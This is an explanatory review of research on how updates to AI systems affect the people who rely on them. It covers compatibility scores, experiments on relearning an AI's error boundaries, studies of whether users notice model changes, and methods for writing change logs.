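# Do change logs and interpretable models help people adapt to updated AI systems?

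## How a more accurate AI can make joint decisions worse

AI systems advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves. A hospital's software predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge, and a doctor decides who gets extra care. Courts similarly use predictions of reoffending, and lenders use predictions of default. Researchers call this AI-advised decision making. Its success depends on the AI's accuracy and on whether the person accepts the right recommendations and catches the wrong ones. The person and the AI should be judged by their joint performance on the task, which accounts for both wrong decisions and the effort of checking.

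With practice, people learn when to rely on an AI system. Someone who has used a system for a year has usually formed a mental model of where it is reliable and where it makes mistakes. This saves work, because the user can accept some recommendations without checking them and examine the rest closely. When the developer releases an update, a new version replaces the deployed model, with or without an announcement. The new version is normally more accurate on average, but it may make errors in cases that experienced users have stopped checking.

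A developer who expects this could write a change log describing how the new version behaves differently from the old one. Or they could deploy an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so that users can see the change for themselves. To judge whether either helps, we first need to know how the loss happens.

### Mental models and error boundaries

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, break AI-advised decision making into a cycle of four steps. A case arrives, the AI recommends an action, the person accepts or overrides it, and the outcome brings a reward or a penalty. The last step is where learning happens. Over many cycles the person can work out the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. (This differs from a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the cases it labels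 one way from the cases it labels the other.)

A mental model is the user's guess at the error boundary. In its simplest form, it marks each case as trust or don't trust. The user may base this guess on different information from the AI's. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her pills when the electronic record doesn't show it. Where the guess is wrong, the user either accepts incorrect outputs (overreliance) or rejects correct ones (underreliance).

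*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of how an update can affect joint decisions. A doctor uses a system that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy, and she follows its advice when placing patients in a costly support programme. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a new version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the system on these patients and takes the wrong action for some of them.

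*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds a variant in which the doctor enters the same three facts about a patient before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. She can now tell that something has changed, but she can't tell from the new output alone which diagnosis was wrong.

### Counting new errors

A new error is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the update study, borrows an idea from software engineering to measure how many new errors an update introduces. Engineers call an update backward compatible if older software still runs on it. An AI update is compatible with one user's mental model if the new version is right on every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. New errors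 on cases where the user never trusted the AI don't count against it.

Developers with thousands of users can't track each one's mental model, so the researchers also define a score that ignores the user and compares only the two versions. The compatibility score is, of the cases the old version got right, the share the new version also gets right:

C(old, new) = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

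A score of 1 means no new errors. The score falls to 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one handled correctly.

Accuracy is a surprisingly poor guide to the compatibility score. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on three real datasets, using 200 examples for the first in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second was more accurate every time. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the compatibility score was 0.72 for predicting reoffending, 0.66 for credit risk and 0.40 for deaths in hospital. For hospital deaths, the better model got wrong 60% of the cases the worse model had got right. Small neural networks scored between 0.53 and 0.76. These scores may be on the low side, since a 25-fold increase in training data is larger than in many routine updates. But the cause is general, because ordinary training compares the new model's answers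 only with the true ones, not with the old model's. Developers can add that comparison, usually with some loss of accuracy.

The score is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't show where the new errors cluster or how much anyone relied on the AI there. In the readmission example, the old system gets 950 of 1,000 patients right and the new one errs on 20. Even if all 20 are new errors, the new system still gets 930 of those 950 right, for a score of 0.98. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of the patients are elderly and all 20 errors fall among them. The AI would then be wrong about one in ten patients in the group where the doctor trusted it most.

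### The box-sorting experiment

Bansal and colleagues built a web-based game to test how an incompatible update affects people's results. The player labels boxes on an assembly line, one at a time, as defective or not. An AI named Marvin recommends a label, and the player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right label. Pressing the button represents doing the task oneself, which takes more time. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing.

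The researchers generated the true labels at random, so players couldn't get better at judging boxes and could only learn when Marvin errs. A typical error boundary was "blue and square," meaning that Marvin was wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answer earned zero on average (0.8 × 4 cents minus 0.2 × 16 cents). Always computing also earned zero. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, the dissertation that grew out of this work, Bansal (2021) adds that players knew the payoffs and Marvin's accuracy from the start but had to discover the error boundary from feedback after each round.

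A game ran for 150 rounds. At round 75 the researchers swapped Marvin for a version that was right 85% of the time, and they compared three kinds of update:

- One group got the higher accuracy with the same error boundary as before.
- A second group got a compatible update. The boundary went from two features to three, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made fewer errors and no new ones.
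- The third group's boundary also went from two features to three, but it now took in boxes that Marvin had previously got right.

A comparison line showed how players did with no update at all.

Scores rose while players learned the first boundary, then settled. After the update, players in the third group had to learn a new boundary before their scores settled again. The third group did worse with the 85% version than players who had kept the 80% version. Players who got the compatible update did better than those with no update.

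This study measured joint performance directly, which few studies of updates do, and it controlled what people could learn, so the cause is hard to dispute. Its main limitation is the lack of a reliable estimate of how much players lost or for how long. Bansal and colleagues present the results after the update as curves, without figures for the gap between groups, so readers can see only how the groups ranked and the shape of the curves. The players were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned about $20 an hour on average. In the companion experiments on mental models, the researchers hired 25 workers per condition and discarded the worst-scoring quarter as probable spammers, though some may have been honest people who learned slowly.

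In Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an account of the study for general readers, the researchers propose explaining how the model has changed in cases where avoiding new errors would reduce accuracy too much. Their experiment did not test this, because no group received a change log or an explanation.

### The loss in dollars and cents

The calculations below use the study's payoffs to illustrate how large such a loss can get. They are not results of the experiment.

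Suppose the old Marvin is right on 80 of 100 boxes. The player knows exactly which ones, so she accepts those 80, computes the other 20 herself, and earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. An updated version is right on 85 boxes. It fixes all 20 old errors but makes 15 new ones, all among the boxes she trusts, so its compatibility score is 65/80, or 0.81. If she keeps her habits and accepts the same 80 boxes, she earns $2.60 on the 65 that are right, at 4 cents each, and loses $2.40 on the 15 that are wrong, at 16 cents each. Her total is $0.20.

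| Situation | Accepted, AI right | Accepted, AI wrong | Checked | Earnings per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, boundary known | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| New version with 15 new errors, old habits | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| New version with 15 new errors, new boundary known | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |
| New version that only removes 5 old errors, old habits | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |

By keeping her old habits, she earns $3.20 less than she would if she knew the new boundary. Of that, $2.40 comes from overreliance on Marvin for the 15 boxes where Marvin now errs. The other $0.80 comes from underreliance, because she still computes 20 boxes that Marvin now gets right. Telling her in a message where the new errors are could in principle recover the $2.40.

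The last row shows a compatible update. It has the same 85% accuracy and the same $3.40 maximum for a player who learns its boundary, but a player who doesn't notice the change loses no money.

With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. In the region the player trusts, the new version is right on 65 of 80 boxes, or 81%. One more new error there would reduce her earnings to zero. This is the worst case for an 85% version, because all 15 of its errors per 100 boxes are new. The result also depends heavily on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If it were 4 cents instead of 16, she would still earn $2.00 with her old habits.

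Relearning gets her to $3.40, only 20 cents more per hundred boxes than with the old version. Until she adjusts, she earns $3.00 less per hundred than with the old version. If she kept her old habits for just 20 boxes and then switched at once to the right ones, she would need another 300 boxes to make up the loss. Whether an incompatible update is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how fast people relearn.

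### Which boundaries people can learn

How quickly people learn an AI's error boundary depends partly on the boundary's shape. Bansal and colleagues varied the shape in the same game, without updating the AI. Players scored higher when one rule described the errors ("red squares") than when it took two ("red squares or small circles"). They scored lower when the boxes had more visible features, because each feature adds possible rules to consider. The dissertation also reports that players with a correct mental model scored higher than those who had a wrong model or were unsure, which links learning the boundary to joint performance.

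The regularity of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin erred on most but not all of the boxes that fitted the rule, and on no others, players still improved over time, but more slowly. When Marvin erred on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, players barely improved, and the share choosing the best action stayed near half.

One worker's record illustrates how someone learns a simple rule about an AI's errors. The AI, Marvin, erred on small circles. The worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles and learned to override it on those too. She slipped again on a red one before finally seeing that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call her early rule over-fitted, since it covered fewer cases than the true one. The opposite fault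 is an over-general rule, such as distrusting everything small. After an update, a user can make both mistakes at once by generalising too far from the first unexpected result while still applying part of the old rule.

Few deployed systems have an error boundary as clean as "small circles". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on generative AI, starts from the observation that a model may answer one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly, and that users can't tell in advance which will happen. Even a model that is very good on average can therefore be hard to use productively, because users can't find where it is reliable. After an update, users will be slow to learn the new boundary if it is fuzzy. But if the old boundary was fuzzy, they may never have learned it, and the update then disrupts less. The readmission example assumes that the doctor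 had a good mental model of the AI before the update.

There is still little evidence on how people respond to different patterns of error, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes. The most relevant recent experiment is in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

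People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had watched the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had watched it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more, and they leave it to later work to vary how easily people can learn the pattern.

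Bids measure willingness to rely on a tool, not joint performance, and no participant in this experiment went through an update. Still, the result suggests that users may respond mainly to how many errors they see and much less to which ones. If so, an update that cuts errors from 20 in 100 to 15 will make them more willing to rely on the system in general, even where it makes new errors.

### How fast people relearn

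The closest measurement of the disruption comes from a case where the AI got worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a 30-trial chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. Players ended up with an advantageous move 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the five trials after it, and 33% in the last five. Of the 48 players whose earlier results were good enough to serve as a baseline, about one in twelve got back to 90% of their former level.

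The moves that players chose before seeing the advice showed no such disruption, so the drop came from the advice and not from a change in how they played. Part of the drop was unavoidable, even for players who adapted quickly, because they no longer had good advice. Ten trials is also a short time to adapt. The pattern of a steep drop followed by a slow, partial recovery carries over to updates. It appeared even though the AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong, a change that is far cruder than most updates and should be easy to notice.

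People's reported beliefs about an AI also change slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 their belief that it would be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials the rating didn't change. When it did, it moved about as far as a standard statistical model of learning would predict. Biswas and colleagues caution that some unchanged ratings may reflect small changes in belief that people rounded away. The ratings also measure belief about the AI in general on that task, whereas an incompatible update requires people to revise their beliefs about particular kinds of case.

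In both experiments, as in the box game, people could learn from each trial, which many real users can't do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Those 10 tended to show better joint results than the rest, though the evidence is tentative and correlational.

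The doctor in the readmission example gets slower and less clear feedback than a player in the game. She waits up to 30 days for an outcome, and if a patient joins the support programme and stays out of hospital, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* assumes that joint performance eventually returns to its earlier level after an update, and describes the period before then as dangerous for patients. In the game, performance settled again within the remaining 75 rounds. Recovery could take much longer when feedback is slow and ambiguous, and the developer might ship the next update before it is complete.

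### When the loss does not arise

All of this assumes that the user can't easily tell whether an output is right. Bansal says explicitly that the mental model matters unless the person can check the AI's recommendation quickly and well. Someone who asks for a word that rhymes with "orchard" can hear at once whether the answer rhymes, so it doesn't matter which version produced it. But someone using a readmission forecast can't check it on the day it's made.

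In the game, computing earns nothing and accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, so a check in effect costs the whole value of a correct decision. Suppose a check cost half a cent instead. A player who checked every box would then earn $3.50 per hundred boxes both before and after the update. A player who knew the old boundary and checked only the doubtful boxes would earn $3.90 before the update, but only $0.90 after it if she kept the same habits. Checking everything would therefore cost her 40 cents per hundred boxes before the update, but protect her if the system changed without notice. However, a long run of good recommendations gives people reason to stop checking, and they then lose this protection.

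## Whether people notice an update, and what a bare notice does

A user who has stopped checking could start again if she noticed that the model had changed, or if the developer told her. Developers often say nothing about an update. Others send a bare notice, a message that there is a new model with no explanation of what changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) studied both users who were told nothing and users who got a bare notice, with software that helps people identify faces in American Civil War photographs.

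### Silent switches between two models

On the website Civil War Photo Sleuth, a user submits a portrait of an unknown person, and a face-recognition model returns a list of similar faces from a database of more than 50,000 photographs. The user decides whether any of them shows the same person. For their first study, Mohanty and colleagues built a copy of the search page and recruited 252 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person did eight searches. For each search, the software randomly picked either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model and did not show which.

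After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy from -100 to 100. From the second search on, they also judged whether the model was the same one as in the previous search. To help them, the screen showed how long the model had taken in both searches, how many results it had returned, whether they had found a match and how they had rated the model's accuracy.

Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 judgements. They were right 56.98% of the time when the model had changed and 38.38% of the time when it hadn't. They therefore said "different" more often when the model was the same (62%) than when it had changed (57%), so their judgements were no use for detecting a switch. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed, but this gap reflects a tendency to answer "different" in both cases. The percentages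 also imply that the model changed in about 56% of the pairs, so answering "different" every time would have been more accurate.

The number of results would have helped people a lot as a cue, since the 2017 model returned 378 per photo on average and the 2021 model returned 20. For nine of the study's 20 photos, the older model returned more than 600 faces, while the newer one never returned more than 142. Yet the number of results had no detectable effect on people's judgements. Response time had no detectable effect either, although the researchers had added 12-second delays to some searches to see whether people would use response time as a cue.

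Participants judged whether the model had changed by their own accuracy ratings. The further apart they had rated two searches, the more likely they were to call the models different. Those ratings depended heavily on whether they had found a match, which depends on the photo as well as the model, so people could think the model had changed when they had only moved from an easy photo to a hard one. One participant thought a new model was considering ethnic features when the model hadn't changed.

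People could tell on average that one model produced better results than the other, but not whether the model had changed since their last search. Without knowing which model they had, they gave the 2021 model an average rating of 34 and the 2017 model 18.

Participants who believed the model had changed worked in much the same way as those who didn't. They scrolled through about two more results, but they compared no more faces and took no more time. This suggests that a bare notice may have little effect, because it only tells people that something has changed. An official message might still influence people more than their own hunch.

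### What users gained from the better model

The newer model was much better at the task. Its recall, the share of true matches in the database that it returned, was higher. So was its average precision, which rises when true matches appear near the top of the list. Mohanty and colleagues also scored the users' decisions against the known answers:

| Measure | 2017 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
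| Model's average precision | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Model's recall | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Users' precision (share of accepted matches that were right) | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Users' recall (share of returned true matches that they accepted) | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Users' false positive rate when the list held no true match | 25.40% | 27.5% |

The researchers' conclusion that joint performance improved only minimally is too pessimistic. They base it on the users' recall, which rose by less than seven points, and their precision, which didn't rise. But the users' recall counts only true matches that the model listed, so a match that the older model failed to return doesn't lower its users' score. Multiplying the model's recall by the users' recall gives a rough estimate of the share of true matches the two found together: 0.54 × 0.56, or about 30%, with the older model, and 0.76 × 0.63, or about 48%, with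 the newer one. The researchers don't report this figure, and it combines averages over photos of very different difficulty, but it suggests that much of the model's improvement carried over to the joint result.

Checking became cheaper too. With the newer model, people spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results.

People were, however, no better at rejecting wrong matches with the newer model. When the list held no true match, the false positive rate was about a quarter with either model, which is overreliance. The newer model did give people fewer chances to make this mistake, because its list lacked a true match for four of the 20 photos, compared with eight for the older model.

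The study doesn't test the loss that Bansal and colleagues found in the box-sorting game, because the software drew a model at random for every search and nobody learned when to trust one version before using the other. On each of the 20 photos, the newer model also returned at least as large a share of the true matches as the older one, which makes it resemble the compatible update in the game. The study is best taken as evidence about whether people notice an update, and even for that, eight searches is little experience. Participants got no better at spotting switches with practice, though Mohanty and colleagues think longer use might help.

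### Ten regular users and a "new model"

In April 2023 the website itself added the 2021 model alongside the old one, with a button for switching between them. For their second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten people who had used the site in the previous six months. These users knew there was a new model, but nobody told them anything about its characteristics. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photos using both models and kept a diary.

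The ten users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Seven generally favoured the new one, often because of its short lists. One user said after scrolling through the first 50 faces "you kinda give up". Another enjoyed searching more when the right face might be far down the page, and thought the old model was more accurate. A third user noticed little difference.

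Their ideas about how the models worked were harder to reconcile:

- One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths. Another thought it looked at hairstyle first, and a third that it could read words written on the photographs.
- Two users found the old model slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results.
- One user was amazed that the new model matched an old man's face to a picture of him when young. Another reported that it returned more youthful-looking soldiers.

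Mohanty and colleagues call these folk theories, meaning mental models built on very little evidence. They could affect how much people rely on the model. For instance, someone who believes the model reads inscriptions may trust it more on photos that have them.

One diary also records a new error. The old model had listed the right face second, but the new model left it out. The user could see this only because the old model was still available for comparison.

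Only the second study told users about the update, but the two studies differ in almost everything else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a notice. The first used paid strangers and photos that the researchers had chosen, while the second used enthusiasts working on photos of their own choice. The enthusiasts also had both versions at hand, which is far more than a bare notice provides. Most importantly, the second study didn't measure performance, so it can't show whether the notice helped anyone identify more people correctly. It also had no group of regular users who got the new model without being told. The diaries support the narrower conclusion that experienced users who knew only that a model was new didn't agree on how it differed from the old one, even with two weeks to compare them.

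### Adapting without noticing

People may not need to notice an update if they can see how good each output is and try again. The best evidence for this comes from image generators. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports an experiment in which 1,893 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Each person used either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. They wrote at least ten prompts, with the target shown beside their results, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of $4 for taking part.

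Participants with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, by about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting afresh. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average quality of the images, the total gain splits into two parts:

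Gain from the model = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

Gain from the prompts = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

The total gain was 0.0164 on the study's similarity scale. The model accounted for 0.0084 of it, or 51%, and the changed prompts for 0.0079, or 48%. The longer prompts didn't help on DALL-E 2, so they helped only with a model that could use the extra detail.

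In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. Those with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the model accounted for about 93% of the gain and the prompts for only 7%, which was not statistically significant. A language model judged which logos were better, so this result depends on that model's judgments. The change in prompts clearly improved results only in the copying task, probably because someone copying a picture can see what is missing and ask for it, while someone designing a logo has no fixed target to compare with.

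These experiments measured the quality of what the person and the model produced together, which is closer to joint performance than a rating of trust is. But no participant went through an update. Each learned one model from scratch, and the "old prompts" came from other people. The copying task shows how much a user could miss by keeping her old prompts, and that beginners can find better ones within ten attempts. A user with a year of habits might be slower. The old prompts also worked better on the new model than on the old one, so a user who kept them would still have gained, though less than she could have, whereas performance fell in the box-sorting game.

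But seeing the output isn't always enough for users to adapt. Jahani and colleagues gave a third group DALL-E 3 but, without telling them, had the language model GPT-4 rewrite each prompt first. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the benefit of having DALL-E 3. Participants could see that their pictures were off, but they didn't know that something was changing their instructions, and ten attempts weren't enough to make up the difference. With logos, the same rewriting had no significant effect.

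The face-matching participants got less feedback than the people copying pictures. Nobody told them whether the matches they accepted were right, so they couldn't learn from the wrong ones.

### A notice can raise trust by itself

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether an update message could win back trust after an AI had made mistakes. The 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly named shapes or animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as rectangles and cats. The other half were shapes invented for the study or little-known animals, such as the markhor. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten, and 80% of the last ten.

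Before the last ten trials, one group read that the AI's underlying model had been updated, then waited through a six-second delay meant to make this more believable. Other groups read an apology, a denial of responsibility or a promise to do better, and one group read nothing. Each group had 30 people per task.

When the AI got worse, trust on a seven-point questionnaire fell by 0.74 points in the shapes task and 0.70 in the animals task. After the AI recovered, people who had read the update message reported about 0.7 points more trust in both tasks than people who had read nothing, and more trust than they had reported at the start. The AI's accuracy was the same for everyone, so a short message raised stated trust by about as much as the drop from 80% to 20% accuracy had lowered it. The update message also raised trust more than the denial and the promise did, but not clearly more than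 the apology.

This message was more than a bare notice, because it opened with an acknowledgement that the participant had lost trust and closed with a hope of regaining it. It also arrived just as the AI improved, so some of the extra trust was deserved. One participant said, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." No group in the experiment saw the message while the AI stayed bad, which is where misplaced trust would do the most damage. The comparison between messages also relies on the questionnaire. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with the AI on each trial, but they don't report whether the update message made people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

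They did use those records to study how people judge an AI on cases they can't check themselves. When the AI had just been right about a familiar item, the odds that a participant would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high. This is a reasonable shortcut if the AI is about equally good at familiar and unfamiliar items. But if an update fixed errors on familiar items and introduced new ones on unfamiliar items, the same shortcut would lead people to trust the AI more on the items where it had got worse.

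A notice that raises trust in general would add to the problem. The doctor in the readmission example needs to trust the new version less on elderly patients and perhaps more on others. If she is told only that the system has a new model, she has no reason to treat the two groups differently, and she could become more confident about both.

### Reactions to chatbot releases

Chatbot companies usually announce their major models, and many users discuss them in public. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written in 20 Reddit forums from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to identify which AI each post mentioned and whether the writer was positive, negative or neutral about it. On a sample of 150 posts, its labels mostly matched those of human readers. The researchers compared the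 shares of positive and negative posts in equal periods before and after each release, counting only posts that mentioned a single model.

Several releases from 2025 produced large changes, in percentage points:

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

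Much of this had little to do with how the new models behaved compared with the old ones. DeepSeek R1 drew so many new users that people kept running into errors and downtime. Posts about it rose from 119 in the period before the release to 2,253 after, so largely different people wrote the posts in the two periods. Claude 4 came out alongside the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool, and most of the new enthusiasm was about coding. Posts about Grok 3 were often about Elon Musk.

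Any collection of posts is also limited as evidence of whether people notice an update. Forum posters are probably more technical than most users, and AI may have written some of the posts. People who name a model in a post already know which model they are talking about. Daily users who never realised their chatbot had changed would have no reason to post about it, so the data can't show how common they are. The periods are also long, averaging 104 days for Google's releases, which can hide a reaction that lasts only a few weeks. Finally, the posts measure satisfaction, and users may like a version that leads them to make more mistakes.

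The reaction to GPT-5 is the most relevant to updates, because it replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT and many users felt the change was forced on them. Some mourned the old model as a companion. Others complained that the new model had broken their writing and coding routines, behaved inconsistently, or seemed like a downgrade. GPT-5.1 later brought a partial recovery, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute more to fading anger than to new enthusiasm. These users knew the model had changed, but many still found that their established ways of using it no longer worked.

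## How to find out what changed between two versions

To tell users more than that a model has changed, a developer must first find out how the new version behaves differently. Published change logs contain little of this information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that give outside developers access to their models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eight kept public release notes, which mostly recorded new models and price changes. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both numbers) documented how the behaviour of existing models had changed, and only two flagged changes that affect safety. DeepSeek used the product name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months, so customers who kept requesting that name received different models over time.

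Some companies may know more about what changed than they publish, but finding out is also difficult. The developer has to run both versions on the same cases, separate real differences from chance, group the cases where the AI's behaviour changed, and describe each group in words users will recognise. Research on these steps measures the AI's behaviour, not how well people and the AI perform together, and rarely involves users.

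### Two numbers that summarise an update

Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, begin with two summary numbers. Both use the loss, a measure of how bad an answer is. In the simplest scoring, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. For each case, let D be the old version's loss minus the new version's, so D is positive where the update helped. Then:

Performance shift: μ = average of D

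Performance inconsistency: σ = standard deviation of D, so σ² = average of (D − μ)²

With right-or-wrong scoring, D is 1 for every old error that the update fixed, −1 for every new error, and 0 for everything else. If fixed errors make up a share a of all cases, and new errors a share b, the formulas become:

μ = a − b

σ² = a + b − (a − b)²

The shift is then just the gain in accuracy. The table shows three invented updates, each raising a system's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

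| Old errors fixed | New errors | Shift μ | Inconsistency σ | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

For a given gain in accuracy, inconsistency is lowest when the update introduces no new errors. Fixed errors also raise inconsistency, so a high value doesn't always mean harm. For example, an update that raises the number of right answers from 50 to 100 out of 100 has an inconsistency of 0.5 but no new errors. The compatibility score counts only new errors, so it is a better warning for users who already rely on the system.

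Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the March and November 2022 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 4,470 questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. The average score rose by 0.038, but only 21.2% of the questions had higher scores, and 14% had lower ones. Some of these drops may only reflect style, since OpenAI had trained the newer version on human feedback and a correct answer scores lower if it is wordier than the reference.

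A reader who has only the shift (μ) and the inconsistency (σ) can calculate the share of cases with new errors, b = (σ² + μ² − μ) ÷ 2. For the update to Google's image-tagging service between November 2020 and February 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues report a shift of 0.007 and an inconsistency of 0.172. The service is right about a case if it tags an object, such as a horse, exactly when the object is in the picture. The two figures imply that the update fixed errors on about 1.8% of cases and introduced new ones on about 1.1%. A customer who read only that accuracy had risen by 0.7 percentage points could not tell that there were roughly six new errors for every ten fixed.

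Newer models also get some questions wrong that their predecessors got right, even when overall accuracy improves. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small open models on several tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions Qwen2.5 had got right. Its compatibility score, the share of earlier right answers it kept, was 0.71. Google's Gemma 2 gained 14.2 points over its predecessor on the same exam but lost a quarter of the earlier right answers.

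The result depends heavily on the task. Of the 1,196 school maths problems the old Qwen model got right, Qwen3 got only 31 wrong, for a score of 0.97. On the exam questions, the old model got fewer than half right, so some of the right answers that Qwen3 lost were probably lucky guesses.

### Telling real changes from chance

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same version can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. Each version answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. For each question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of right answers by the change that random variation would typically produce, and counted the change as real if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

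By this test, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 improved performance on 15.3% of the questions and worsened it on 12.7%, for a net gain in accuracy of 2.8 points. Randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines, so the 12.7% figure needs some caution. The threshold is also lenient, because a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count as a change, and a model that gets a question right half the time will often vary by that much. But most of the shifts were far larger, with a median of nine answers in ten among the Qwen questions that changed.

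Cacioli also tested how well a developer could detect changes by asking each question only once, using the update from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those were noise according to the ten-run comparison. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions classed as changed in the ten-run comparison. A change log built from single runs would therefore contain many false entries and omit many true ones. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly consistent scores, with a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means no random variation.

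These comparisons need correct answers, which developers often lack for real users' requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simpler statistic: the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from answering to declining or from acting to asking a human. This shows the developer which requests to inspect, but it misses any case where both versions answer and only one is right.

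Sheng and Lu tested whether other signals could pick out new errors. A useless signal ranks a random new error above a random other case half the time. On the Qwen exam questions, the new model's confidence ranked the new error higher 85% of the time when the researchers looked only at questions the old version had got right, and 63% of the time without that restriction. A measure of how far the update had moved the model's probabilities for the possible answers reached 75%. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates, so a developer can't rely on one to replace checking the answers.

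Even a perfect list of the questions on which a model changed would be of little use to users, who will ask different ones. They need to know which kinds of question were affected. MMLU-Pro labels its questions by subject, so Cacioli could see that Llama 3.1 had got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen3 had got worse at law and better at the other three. Most collections of photographs or user requests have no such labels.

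### Finding and naming slices

A slice is a group of cases that share a describable feature, such as black-and-white photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues built a three-phase process for finding the slices where an update changed performance and turning them into a change log.

Software first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups images that are similar and on which the two versions show a similar pattern of right and wrong answers. The developer can adjust how much weight each kind of similarity gets. Giving more weight to the answers produces groups that explain more of the change but are harder to describe. A language model then proposes phrases, and the software labels each group with the phrase whose embedding is closest to the group's centre.

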